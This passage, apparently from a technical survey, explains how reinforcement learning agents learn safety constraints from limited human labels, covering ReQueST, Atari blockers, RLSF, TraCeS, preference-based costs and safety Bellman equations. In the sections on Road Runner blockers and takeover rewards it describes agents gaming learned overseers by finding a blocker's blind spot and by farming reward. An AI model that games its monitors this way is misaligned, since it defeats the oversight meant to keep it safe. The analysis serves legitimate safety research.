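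Disputed states also differ in how much they matter. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies this for reward labels, using a fixed set of recorded transitions. Its method, SURE, scores each transition by multiplying the reward model's uncertainty about it by a measure of how easily the agent can get from it to states that currently look valuable. In a world with 48 states, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return achieved with all 4,096 transitions labelled, while choosing transitions at random needed 132.

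On a large simulated maze, SURE, which combines uncertainty and reachability, reached the 95% level with labels for 0.15% of the states, while uncertainty alone needed 2.79% and reachability alone 2.51%. Its drawback for safety labels is that it gives low priority to hazards away from the high-reward routes, which is sensible only as long as the agent keeps to those routes.

### Labelling invented states

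*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a three-stage method that shows the labeller hypothetical situations, so that they can label a hazard without the agent going near it.

The method first trains a model of the environment on recordings of random actions or careful demonstrations. It then searches for hypothetical trajectories that would be informative to label. A person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a set of neural networks learns to predict those marks. The search, labelling and training repeat until the person is satisfied with the predictions. An agent acts in the real environment only after that, using the environment model and the label predictions to plan ahead.

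The search looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- ones on which the networks disagree most, because labels there are likely to change the predictions;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to supply examples of unsafe states;
- ones that differ most from the trajectories already labelled.

Labeling the lowest-reward trajectories addresses the ratio ρ directly, because the search produces blunders and the person doesn't have to wait for the agent to make them. In a car-racing game, leaving out these trajectories hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind.

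The clearest safety result comes from a navigation task on a square with a goal region and a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner next to it during the test. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, whose queries covered only states the agent had visited, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents crashed in 75% of test runs. A chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows a success rate of roughly 60% to 80% for ReQueST, so some of its runs reached neither the goal nor the trap.

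This test favoured ReQueST because the labeller was a program that always gave the right answer, and the method could place its invented states anywhere on the square without working out how the agent might get there. When the agent started in the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than labelling real states, and sometimes did worse. Its advantage comes from covering places that training misses, so it disappears when training misses nothing important.

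Invented states also have to make sense to the labeller. ReQueST has a setting that controls how much it favours realistic trajectories over informative ones. In the square environment, it needed unrealistic jumps to find the trap. In the racing game, the most realistic setting worked best, because people would find it hard to judge strange images of a track.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the experiment with real people and a more complicated world, in which an agent collects apples on a platform without falling off. Contractors spent 160 hours carefully exploring the platform to provide data for the world model, and another 10 hours drawing curves that rated each moment of generated clips. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900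 times even in its best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. However, the ReQueST agent was less capable, eating two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

Labelling took only 10 of the 170 hours, so inventing states shifts most of the work from judging situations to recording them. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with the three simple marks, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so there was again a shortage of rare examples, this time of successes.

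### When the invented states are wrong

A world model can be least reliable in hazardous states. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on data in which the robot never entered the failure region. When they simulated the robot driving into that region, the model predicted that the robot would jump to a safe place. A person shown a clip of this prediction would correctly label the clip safe, even though the real robot would be in the failure region.

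In a more successful experiment, Rahtz and colleagues removed every fall from their data, retrained the world model and collected new feedback, and the agent was about as safe as before. This is probably because their contractors had still walked near the edge, and the feedback marked those positions as bad. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks have no such warning zone. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until its grip opens.

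Disagreement between networks does not reliably reveal these errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car on a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. An ensemble of predictors continued to agree, and its uncertainty score stayed below the warning threshold until the car crashed. Labelling only the states where the networks disagree would have left that patch unlabelled. The same would happen on the floor if every network had learned "avoid signs". SABRE's region of disagreement accounts for every rule that fits the labels, whereas an ensemble contains only the few rules that training found. Checking the world model's average accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes from a survey of the field that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety.

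### Spending a fixed budget

If the agent will work in the same conditions it trained in, and mistakes in training do little harm, labelling the states it visits is simple and hard to improve on. Otherwise, a team with 500 labels could divide them as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Set aside 100 labels for states drawn at random from those the agent is likely to meet, and keep them out of training. They are an inefficient way to learn a rule, but the candidate rules play no part in choosing them, so they can expose a hazard that all the candidates miss. If the finished rule misses no hazard among the 100, its rate of missed hazards in such states is below 3% with 95% confidence. A hundred labels cannot support a stronger claim.
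2. Collect about 100 labels on hazards before the agent learns to avoid them, from old recordings of failures, from a simulator, or from a beginner agent that a person can block. In Pong, each example of a dangerous move cost about 600 times as much once the agent had become careful.
3. Spend about 200 labels where candidate rules disagree and the agent could plausibly go. Do this in small batches and refit the rules after each one, because every batch changes what is in dispute. The results for SURE are the main argument for using both criteria. If whole regions remain unexplored, send some labels there too: *COLLIE* (2026), a method for learning varied skills from sparse human feedback, covered more safe states by favouring under-explored regions than three variants of it did.
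4. Use the last 100 on invented states, for hazards too dangerous or too rare to record. Keep them close to situations that the world model has data on, and let the labeller answer "I can't tell".
5. Check the finished rule against the 100 labels from step 1. If it misses a hazard that none of the candidate rules would have caught, more labels of the same kind will not fix it. The team has to add whatever the rules leave out, such as a sensor for loose tiles, and then draw a fresh random sample, because the old one has now influenced the choice of rules.

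## Learning a constraint model from human judgements

Once a team has its labels, it can train a constraint model on them to label the other states. This is harder if people labelled whole runs instead of single actions, because the labels don't show which of several hundred steps was wrong and the learner has to infer it.

### Imitating a person who blocks actions

The Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues used labels on single actions. Besides the Pong rule about the bottom of the screen, they declared two other outcomes catastrophic: shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The method goes as follows:

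1. A new agent starts to play, with the game slowed down so that a person can keep up. Two of the researchers did this job, for about 4.5 hours per game. The person sees the screen and the action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
2. The software stores each screen and proposed action, along with whether the person blocked it.
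3. The game pauses while a small image-recognition network learns to predict the person's decisions. For each screen and action it outputs a score between 0 and 1.
4. The researchers set a low threshold, and the network blocks every action that scores above it.
5. The network, which they call the blocker, takes over from the person. The game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, and the blocker never stops watching.

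Each blocked action also needs a replacement. In Pong the blocker always moves the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it keeps the agent's move but removes the shot. In Road Runner the agent must choose again, and the blocker always allows the action it scores as least dangerous, so the agent has at least one move left.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still 100 deaths per million frames.

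In Space Invaders, the agent starts each game on the left, and once the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the person had nothing to block there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for examples there would take 70 hours. Instead, they started some episodes in the centre or on the right, which gave them labels for all three barriers, so they did not rely on the network to generalise from one barrier to the others.

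A blocker can also oversee agents other than the one it learned from. The Pong blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents with different network designs or a different learning algorithm, and by a "catastrophe loving" agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. All of these agents still mastered the game.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a team tests its blocker on 1,000 actions that it kept out of training, 20 of them dangerous. These invented figures show a typical trade-off:

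| Block if the score exceeds | Dangerous actions allowed (of 20) | Safe actions blocked (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 300 |

The bottom row looks safe, but it is based on only 20 examples. A blocker that allowed one in ten dangerous actions would still pass this test 12% of the time.

Conformal calibration sets a score threshold that limits the probability of missing an unsafe action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) takes n unsafe actions that were not used in training and sorts them by score. It then picks a tolerable miss rate δ and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. The next unsafe action then has a probability of at most δ of scoring below the threshold.

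With 120 unsafe actions, the number in the Pong training data, a miss rate of 5% gives k = 6, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. A miss rate of 1% gives k = 1. For miss rates below 1/121, or about 0.8%, k is zero and the method gives no threshold. Guaranteeing at most one miss in 10,000 would take 9,999 unsafe examples. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher miss rate.

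Unsafe examples are hard to collect, so it helps to use each one for both fitting and calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits and calibrates a warning system on the same 25 unsafe trajectories by comparing new states with their nearest neighbours. Using a random forest (a standard classifier) required holding back 10 of the 25 for calibration. By the formula above, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 4% with 25 examples and 9% with 10. Fitting the system to safe trajectories as well reduced false alarms and preserved the guarantee.

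All of this assumes that the new unsafe action comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples. An agent that keeps learning while the blocker monitors it can break that assumption.

### Why training finds the blocker's mistakes

In Road Runner, learning agents often discover that they can score more by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than they would on the harder second level. The blocker is meant to stop the agent from doing this.

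An early version of the blocker worked for 16 million frames, but then the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looks different from most others in the game, which is presumably why the network failed to classify it as dangerous.

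The agent could do this without any information about the blocker. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways to die profitably and the blocker recognises 999 of them. At first, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The agent receives a penalty for each blocked attempt and points for each success, so training shifts it towards the one way the blocker misses. Eventually, almost all its attempts use that way, though the unchanged blocker would still score 99.9% on the original test.

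For this to happen, the agent has to find a mistake by chance and then gain from it. In ordinary Pong it gains nothing, because the game gives no points for entering the forbidden zone. Even the catastrophe-loving agent was rewarded for this only in an earlier, modified version of the game. Its failure to get past the blocker is therefore good evidence about an agent that tries often, but weaker evidence about one that gains each time it succeeds.

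After the failure, Saunders and colleagues looked for wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the network. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They found some of the errors quickly by checking frames where the network disagreed with the person's label. Such errors matter more here than in ordinary classification, because a person who lets a dangerous frame through by mistake trains the network to classify similar frames as safe, and the agent then has millions of frames in which to exploit the mistake.

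Corrections to old data can't cover everything the agent will do later, so Saunders and colleagues also suggested bringing the person back whenever the agent's behaviour shifts. Newer systems update the overseer continuously. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model of when a person would intervene, and the robot asks for help when its actions differ from what the person would do. Earlier methods had the robot ask when it was uncertain, so it rarely asked in familiar states, even if it was behaving wrongly.

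*UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by using a second learning agent to decide when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over in an emergency. An overseer that keeps learning can adapt when the first agent's behaviour changes, but a team would have to keep retesting it.

### What a block leaves open

Blocking one action doesn't show the agent what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor intervenes if it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid interventions by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. An algorithm that only minimised interventions learned to stay away.

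How far a person's interventions narrow the choice of policy depends on when the person blocks an action. Only the best policy avoids all interventions if the person blocks every action except the best one, but if they block just one bad action in one state, many policies do, including many useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from an existing policy with some knowledge of the task and penalise changes to it, so the agent changes its behaviour mainly where interventions require it.

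The Atari agents did not have this problem because the game's score gave them a goal. "Stay off the ground" is also fine as a pure safety judgement. It becomes a problem when a team counts the falling number of interventions as evidence that the agent is learning its task.

### Labels on whole runs

Judging every action is slow, so some methods collect judgements on longer stretches of behaviour. RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), the method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, splits each run into segments, and an evaluator judges whether each one contains an unsafe state. A segment can be a single step or the entire run.

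Let p(s, a) be the network's estimate of the probability that action a is safe in state s. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the natural estimate for a segment is the product of p over its steps. For long segments this product is tiny, which makes training unstable. If p is 0.9 at each of 500 steps, the product is about 10⁻²³.

RLSF avoids the problem with a substitution. The probability that a segment is unsafe should be 1 minus the product of all the p's. RLSF uses the product of all the (1 − p)'s instead. With y = 1 for a segment labelled safe and y = 0 for one labelled unsafe, the loss for each segment becomes

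L = −[ y · Σ log p(sₜ, aₜ) + (1 − y) · Σ log(1 − p(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

where the sums run over the steps. This is the ordinary loss for classifying single steps, with each step inheriting the label of its segment. The paper proves that L is never smaller than the original loss, so reducing L also puts a ceiling on the original.

Many of the inherited labels are wrong, but only in one direction. An unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe, so it always inherits the right label. A safe step inherits the wrong label whenever it shares a segment with an unsafe one. The loss is lowest when

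p(s, a) = g / (g + b)

where g is how often the step occurs in safe segments and b is how often it occurs in unsafe ones. RLSF prohibits the step if p is below ½, which means that it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

### Clearing the innocent steps

Suppose a delivery robot makes ten runs, and a labeller judges six safe and four unsafe. Crossing a wet patch is the only unsafe step, and no step occurs twice in a run.

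| Step | Safe runs with this step | Unsafe runs with this step | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dock | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | allowed |
| Use the main corridor | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | allowed |
| Cross the wet patch | 0 | 4 | 0 | prohibited |
| Turn at the far doorway | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | prohibited |

All six safe runs began by leaving the dock, as did all four unsafe ones, so the model permits that step. It needlessly prohibits the turn at the doorway, which is harmless but which the robot usually makes just after crossing the wet patch. Five more safe runs that reach the doorway by another route would raise the turn's score to 6/10, and the model would then permit it too.

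The team could also split each unsafe run in two just after the wet patch. The turn would then be in its own segment and receive four "safe" labels, but this would require four extra judgements. Only one-step segments are guaranteed to remove this kind of error.

The method does badly if most runs are unsafe. If the robot had crossed the wet patch in eight of its ten runs, leaving the dock would score 2/10, and the constraint model would forbid the robot to start. This was a concern in the paper's driving simulations, where an untrained agent drove so dangerously that a labeller would have had to mark every long segment unsafe, so the researchers used single-step labels instead.

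Under this rule the constraint model misses no hazards, so a policy that stays within the cost limit according to the model also does so in reality. But the proof assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes and that every state and action appears in the labelled runs. It therefore covers extending labels from runs to the actions within them, but not to states outside those runs. For such states, g and b are both zero, the formula gives no value, and the network's output depends on how it generalises from other states.

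RLSF aims to reduce the number of such states by requesting labels for runs that contain new states. It converts each state into a short binary code in which each digit records which side of a random plane the state lies on, so similar states usually share a code. A run goes to the labeller if it contains enough states whose codes have never appeared in the labelled data. The number of queries falls automatically as the agent reaches fewer new states. In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 queries and led to better policies than choosing 2,000 at random or by the network's uncertainty.

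On seven of eleven benchmark tasks, agents trained with RLSF came within roughly 80% of the best run by an agent given the true costs. For limits on speed or position, one label per run was enough. Tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step, because the agent touches an obstacle only briefly. On one of these tasks, RLSF used labels for roughly 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million labels. A script supplied them, but at the 0.8 seconds per label that Saunders and colleagues measured, a person would need 73 days of continuous work.

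### Moving a constraint model to another body

A constraint model learned with one agent can also be used to train another. The RLSF experiments used a model learned with a simple robot called Point to train a four-legged robot called Doggo, with no further labels. In one task, Doggo had to circle without leaving a safe zone. It broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for a Doggo trained on the true costs, but its return was lower (2.00 compared with 2.69). In a second task, with obstacles and a cost limit of 40, it had a cost of 37 and a return of 1.20, compared with 41 and 1.45 for the Doggo trained on the true costs.

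One would expect fewer violations and a lower return from a model whose errors are mostly needless prohibitions, though with three training runs per condition the differences may be partly luck. The transfer was possible because the researchers had removed the robot's speed and acceleration from the model's inputs, leaving only its readings of the surroundings. As a result, the model can't learn hazards that depend on the robot's own motion, such as a corner that is safe at walking pace but dangerous at a run.

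### Sharing out the blame when the limit is unknown

In RLSF, a single unsafe state makes a segment unsafe, and the designer knows how much total cost is acceptable. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) drops both assumptions. Each run gets one label for whether its total cost stayed within a budget, and the learner knows neither the costs nor the budget. The budget in their tests was 25, so a run with 25 costly steps still counted as safe.

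Their method, TraCeS, trains a network to estimate the probability Pₜ that a run is still safe after step t. The score for each step is the ratio

Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁

with P set to 1 before the first step. If the estimates over four steps are 0.98, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.49, the scores are 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 1, and the third step takes most of the blame. Multiplying the scores gives back the estimate for the whole run, 0.49, so the network can learn them from whole-run labels alone. No score can exceed 1, which means that good behaviour later in a run never makes up for earlier damage.

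Reinforcement learning adds quantities up over time, so TraCeS uses the logarithms of the scores. It requires their expected discounted sum to stay above log 0.9, which corresponds roughly to keeping 90% of runs safe. Whether a step exceeds the budget depends on earlier steps, so the network also keeps a summary of the run so far, which the agent's policy receives as an extra input.

TraCeS kept the average true cost below the limit of 25 on all twelve simulated tasks. Low and Kumar also ran RLSF on eight of these tasks, and TraCeS needed fewer labelled runs on six of them. RLSF went over the limit on one of the eight, although it was given the budget. TraCeS was given neither the true costs nor the budget, which reduced its reward somewhat. On one running task it earned 2,373, compared with 3,008 for an agent given both. A script again supplied the labels.

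Low and Kumar also checked how the blame is distributed across steps. Stretches with no true cost get little, as they should. The few steps just after the total passes 25 get the most, while earlier costly steps get some, but often much less. This is reasonable for a budget but would be a poor basis for a prohibition, because the same collision can look nearly harmless as the third of a run and disastrous as the twenty-sixth.

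Gelo and colleagues use differences instead of ratios. Their network predicts the total cost of a run from its beginning, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. Violations fell roughly fivefold on simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. They also tested the method with bad labels, moving the stop signal by up to 15 steps or flipping the labels of 20% of the runs, and it was more robust to these errors than two simpler methods. They warn that the method learns statistical associations with failure, which may not be causes. The turn at the far doorway is one such association.

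### Asking which of two runs is safer

People often find it easier to compare two runs than to score one. The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers run 1 depends on how much lower its cost is:

P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a model can rank runs correctly and still estimate their costs badly. Suppose the limit on average cost is 20 and four runs cost 5, 10, 15 and 90. Their average is 30, which is over the limit. A model that estimates the last cost as 25 and the others correctly has the order right and puts only the last run above 20, as it should. But its estimated average is 13.75, so the policy appears safe. Real costs often have such extremes, because a robot that has hit one obstacle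 is likely to hit another soon.

The proposed remedy is a "dead zone", which requires the model during training to put each unsafe run above the limit by at least a margin δ. This stretches the upper end of the cost estimates. The table lists average true cost, then average return, for three navigation tasks.

| Task (cost limit) | True costs known | Dead zone | RLSF | Plain comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
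| Goal (20) | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 8.2 / 5.8 | 27.0 / 24.3 |
| Push (35) | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 20.1 / 1.1 | 41.9 / 4.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 4.3 / −2.0 | 50.8 / 9.0 |

The plain comparison model exceeds the limit every time. RLSF stays far below it but hardly does the task. The RLSF paper reported much better results with single-step labels on versions of Goal and Push. Li and colleagues describe RLSF as learning from segments, so it is probably so cautious here because safe steps inherited "unsafe" labels from their segments.

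Too large a margin δ makes the agent overcautious. The constraint model also needs new labels as the agent learns. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on comparisons collected beforehand, the agent's cost rose to 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit. As in Road Runner, the agent had moved on to behaviour that the old labels did not cover. The method also assumes that people's comparisons contain no errors.

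### Safety that a crowd never mentions

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study data from many users who compare runs according to their own goals, without being asked about safety. One user prefers a fast robot and another a slow one, but all of them dislike runs with unsafe actions. Lin and Brown aim to extract this shared dislike and apply it to a new task whose reward ignores safety.

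In Lin and Brown's model, each user's reward is a personal reward minus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe action. If runs have L steps, personal rewards lie between −R and R per step, and K is greater than 2LR, then every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. For example, if runs have 100 steps and personal rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total personal rewards of two runs differ by at most 200, so a penalty above 200 is enough. They prove that a single Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons from these users also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one.

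An agent trained on the sum of this learned reward and the reward for the new task may pursue the majority's favourite speed instead of its own task. This can happen because the learned reward also contains the crowd's personal goals, and a second theorem shows that a large enough majority determines the entire ranking. With ten possible runs, a group that supplies more than 90% of the comparisons always determines the ranking, and a smaller share can be enough. The result of adding the rewards also depends heavily on the weight given to each.

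Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their method groups the comparisons by inferred user type and trains a low-level policy, or skill, for each type. For a new task, a high-level policy learns which skill to use at each moment, optimising only the task reward. Every skill is trained to suit users who dislike unsafe actions, so combinations of them should be safe too. The proven limit on violations becomes looser the further the skills are from perfect.

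On six simulated tasks, the method's two variants reduced safety costs to 2–3% of those of an agent trained on the task reward alone, and they earned 92–93% of the return of an agent that knew the true safety penalty. Adding the rewards with equal weights gave 5% of the costs and 82% of the return. The gap widened when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others. On one task, though, a variant had 17% of the safety costs of the agent trained on the task reward alone. All of these tests used computer-generated comparisons. In a very small language task, where the agent chose between pairs of canned responses, the safety cost fell from 0.24 to zero while the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

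Unlike a blocker, this method never has to classify an unlabelled state. It keeps the agent close to behaviour that the crowd's data covers, so the agent mostly stays out of other states. However, it cannot distinguish safety from anything else that all the users want. If they all dislike noise, for example, the skills will also be quiet. A hazard that most users overlook will not affect the skills. Safety also got worse when Lin and Brown flipped some of the comparisons at random, but the task return hardly changed, so a team that monitored only the return would have missed the decline.

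## Carrying labels back from failures to earlier states

A constraint model relies on resemblance between states, so it can miss a danger that isn't visible yet. When a robot jerks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, the bag looks intact for a moment, but the sweets will fall out whatever the robot does next. The learner can still extend a label from the spill to that earlier moment by working backwards, using information about how the system moves.

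### The failure set and the states that lead to it

The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has happened, such as one with sweets on the table. People can often label these from a single picture. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and all other states from which no choice of actions avoids failure. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls it the backward reachable set. A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of how likely an action is to lead to a failure later.

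To compute the tube, let ℓ(s) be a number that is negative in the failure set and positive everywhere else, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows s after action a. Define V(s) as the lowest ℓ the agent will ever meet if it starts in s and always acts as safely as possible. V then satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Because of the minimum, one visit to the failure set makes V negative whatever happens afterwards. In an ordinary value function, which adds up rewards, later gains can make up for an early loss. The maximum is there because the agent can choose its safest action. The tube is the set of states where V is negative, and actions that lead into it from outside are prohibited.

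### A corridor with a drop

Suppose a corridor has five cells and cell 5 is a drop. Somebody has labelled only the drop, so ℓ is −1 in cell 5 and the learner sets ℓ to +1 in the other four cells. At each step the robot tries to move one cell forward or back (moving back from cell 1 leaves it where it is). On ice, it slides one cell forward whatever it tries.

| Floor | V in cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Prohibited action |
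|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | forward from 4 |
| Ice in cells 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | forward from 2 |
| Ice in cells 1 to 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | none helps |

The second row comes from starting with V = ℓ and applying the equation to all the cells repeatedly. On the first pass, both actions in cell 4 lead to the drop, so V(4) becomes −1. On the second pass, both actions in cell 3 lead to a value of −1, so V(3) becomes −1 too. On the third, going forward from cell 2 leads to −1 but going back leads to +1, so V(2) stays at 1 and the process stops. Cell 2 is the last cell where the robot can turn back. The process has extended one unsafe label to cells 3 and 4 and ruled out going forward from cell 2, two cells before the ice ends.

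With ice all the way, there is no such point and the label spreads to the start of the corridor. On the dry floor it doesn't spread at all, because cell 4 has one fatal action and one safe one. The largest of several numbers is negative only if all of them are, so a state becomes unsafe only when every action there is bad. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, state this for systems without randomness and yes-or-no labels. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) gives a version for patients, in which a state is a dead end exactly when every treatment has the worst possible value. (An expert who keeps away from the drop also keeps off the ice, so demonstrations tend to reveal the tube rather than the failure set.)

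Some safety critics estimate how often the agent fails under its current policy, rather than whether it could avoid failure under another policy. If the robot usually walks forward, such a critic marks all four dry cells as doomed, although one step back would save it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) points out that a critic tied to the task policy can mislabel safe states as dead ends, and instead uses a critic for the best recovery policy.

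### Two solutions to one equation

The safety Bellman equation can have more than one solution. On the dry floor, setting V = −1 in every cell also satisfies it, because each cell counts as doomed if all its neighbours do. Repeated passes that start from V = ℓ never reach this solution, but a neural network might, because it starts from arbitrary values.

Castellano and colleagues prove that, with yes-or-no labels, every solution except this all-unsafe one identifies a region where the agent can stay forever without failing. Their algorithm avoids that solution by training on some states already known to be safe. In the dry corridor, one such state is enough. If cell 1 is safe, then cell 2 has a safe action and is safe too, and the same reasoning applies to each cell up to cell 4. Two rooms with no door between them would each need a known safe state.

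The more common remedy is a discount, which Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

This version has exactly one solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues, and that the solution approaches the exact V as γ approaches 1. A network Q(s, a) can learn this solution from recorded steps by moving its output towards the right-hand side, with the largest Q in the next state replacing the largest V.

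Discounting gives distant failures less weight. In a long icy corridor, a robot k steps from the drop gets V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, that is −0.8 one step away and −0.31 four steps away, but +0.04 seven steps away, so the critic misses the hazard there even though the robot is just as certain to fall. Raising γ to 0.99 moves the change of sign out to 69 steps. Designers can also block every action whose value is below some positive threshold, but this blocks more safe actions too.

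### Spreading a person's corrections

A person who takes over the controls gives another kind of label. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, had people watch an agent drive and hold down a button to take over whenever they liked. During a takeover, the software records the person's action a_h and the action a_n that the agent proposed, but carries out only the person's. Training then fits a value function Q with two losses. The first covers the takeovers:

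J_PV = average of (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

It pulls the person's action towards +1 and the overruled action towards −1. The second is a temporal-difference loss, which compares the value of one step with the value of the next. It covers all recorded steps, including those where the agent drove alone:

J_TD = average of (Q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))²

This version leaves out the reward usually added to the second term, so values other than zero can come only from the takeovers. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q.

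Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use a reward of −1 for the actions a person overrules, because its updates require the state that followed each action and the agent never carried out the overruled ones. If the person's actions are also given a reward of +1, only the +1 affects training. The agent receives it at every step of a takeover, so it can collect reward by driving badly enough that the person keeps taking over. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that an agent trained this way learned nothing, however much the person helped.

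Their main driving test used MetaDrive, a simulator with heavy traffic, and tested the agents on roads they had not trained on:

| Driver | Training steps | Crashes in training | Test drives that arrived | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| The same without J_TD | 40,500 | 70 | 22% | 1.28 |
| Imitating only the takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 51,000 | 56 | 5% | 1.98 |
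| Reinforcement learning on a reward (TD3) | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| Person alone | – | – | 97% | 0.39 |

The second row shows how much the agent gains from spreading the values to unlabelled steps. Training was much safer than with TD3, but the trained agent crashed about twice as often per drive as TD3's. With a gamepad instead of a keyboard, 92% of test drives reached their destination, with 1.31 crashes per drive.

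In CARLA, another driving simulator, the agent completed 73% of routes after 24,000 steps, compared with 60% for the best rival method that learned from takeovers. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, it learned to drive in 16 minutes with 1,200 steps of human control, while TD3 needed 300,000 steps for a similar result. In the grid-world task, the agent had to find a door, open it and reach a goal in the next room. Proxy value propagation solved this task, but DQN, the standard algorithm it was built on, did not. Proxy value propagation also beat DQN in an easier one-room world and a harder four-room one.

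Peng and colleagues prove that the expected discounted number of undesired actions during training is at most (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ), where κ is how often the person misses a bad action, ε is how often the person's own action is bad, ψ is the share of steps under human control, and γ is the discount factor. If κ is 0.1%, ε is 1%, ψ is 37% and γ is 0.99, the limit is 0.47. It applies only while the person is there to take over, so it does not cover the test drives.

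### Where the −1 labels stop

The −1 labels spread much less than the +1 labels. When the person overrules the agent in state s′, one action there gets a value near +1 and another gets a value near −1. J_TD updates the step that led to s′ using only the best action in s′, so the target is γ × 1 = 0.99 and the −1 has no effect. A −1 could pass back only if every action in s′ had a negative value, but each takeover gives one action a value near +1. J_TD doesn't update the overruled action either, because there is no record of what it would have led to. The −1 can therefore spread only through the network's shared parameters.

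This is harmless if the person takes over in time. In the corridor with ice in cells 3 and 4, a person who takes over in cell 2 labels "forward" −1 and "back" +1, and the robot correctly learns that moving from cell 1 to cell 2 is fine. If the person reacts too late and first pulls back in cell 3, the robot slides on towards the drop, but "back" in cell 3 still gets +1. The target for going forward from cell 2, the fatal step, is then 0.99. A safety critic with a label on the drop would have carried −1 back through cells 4 and 3 and prohibited that step.

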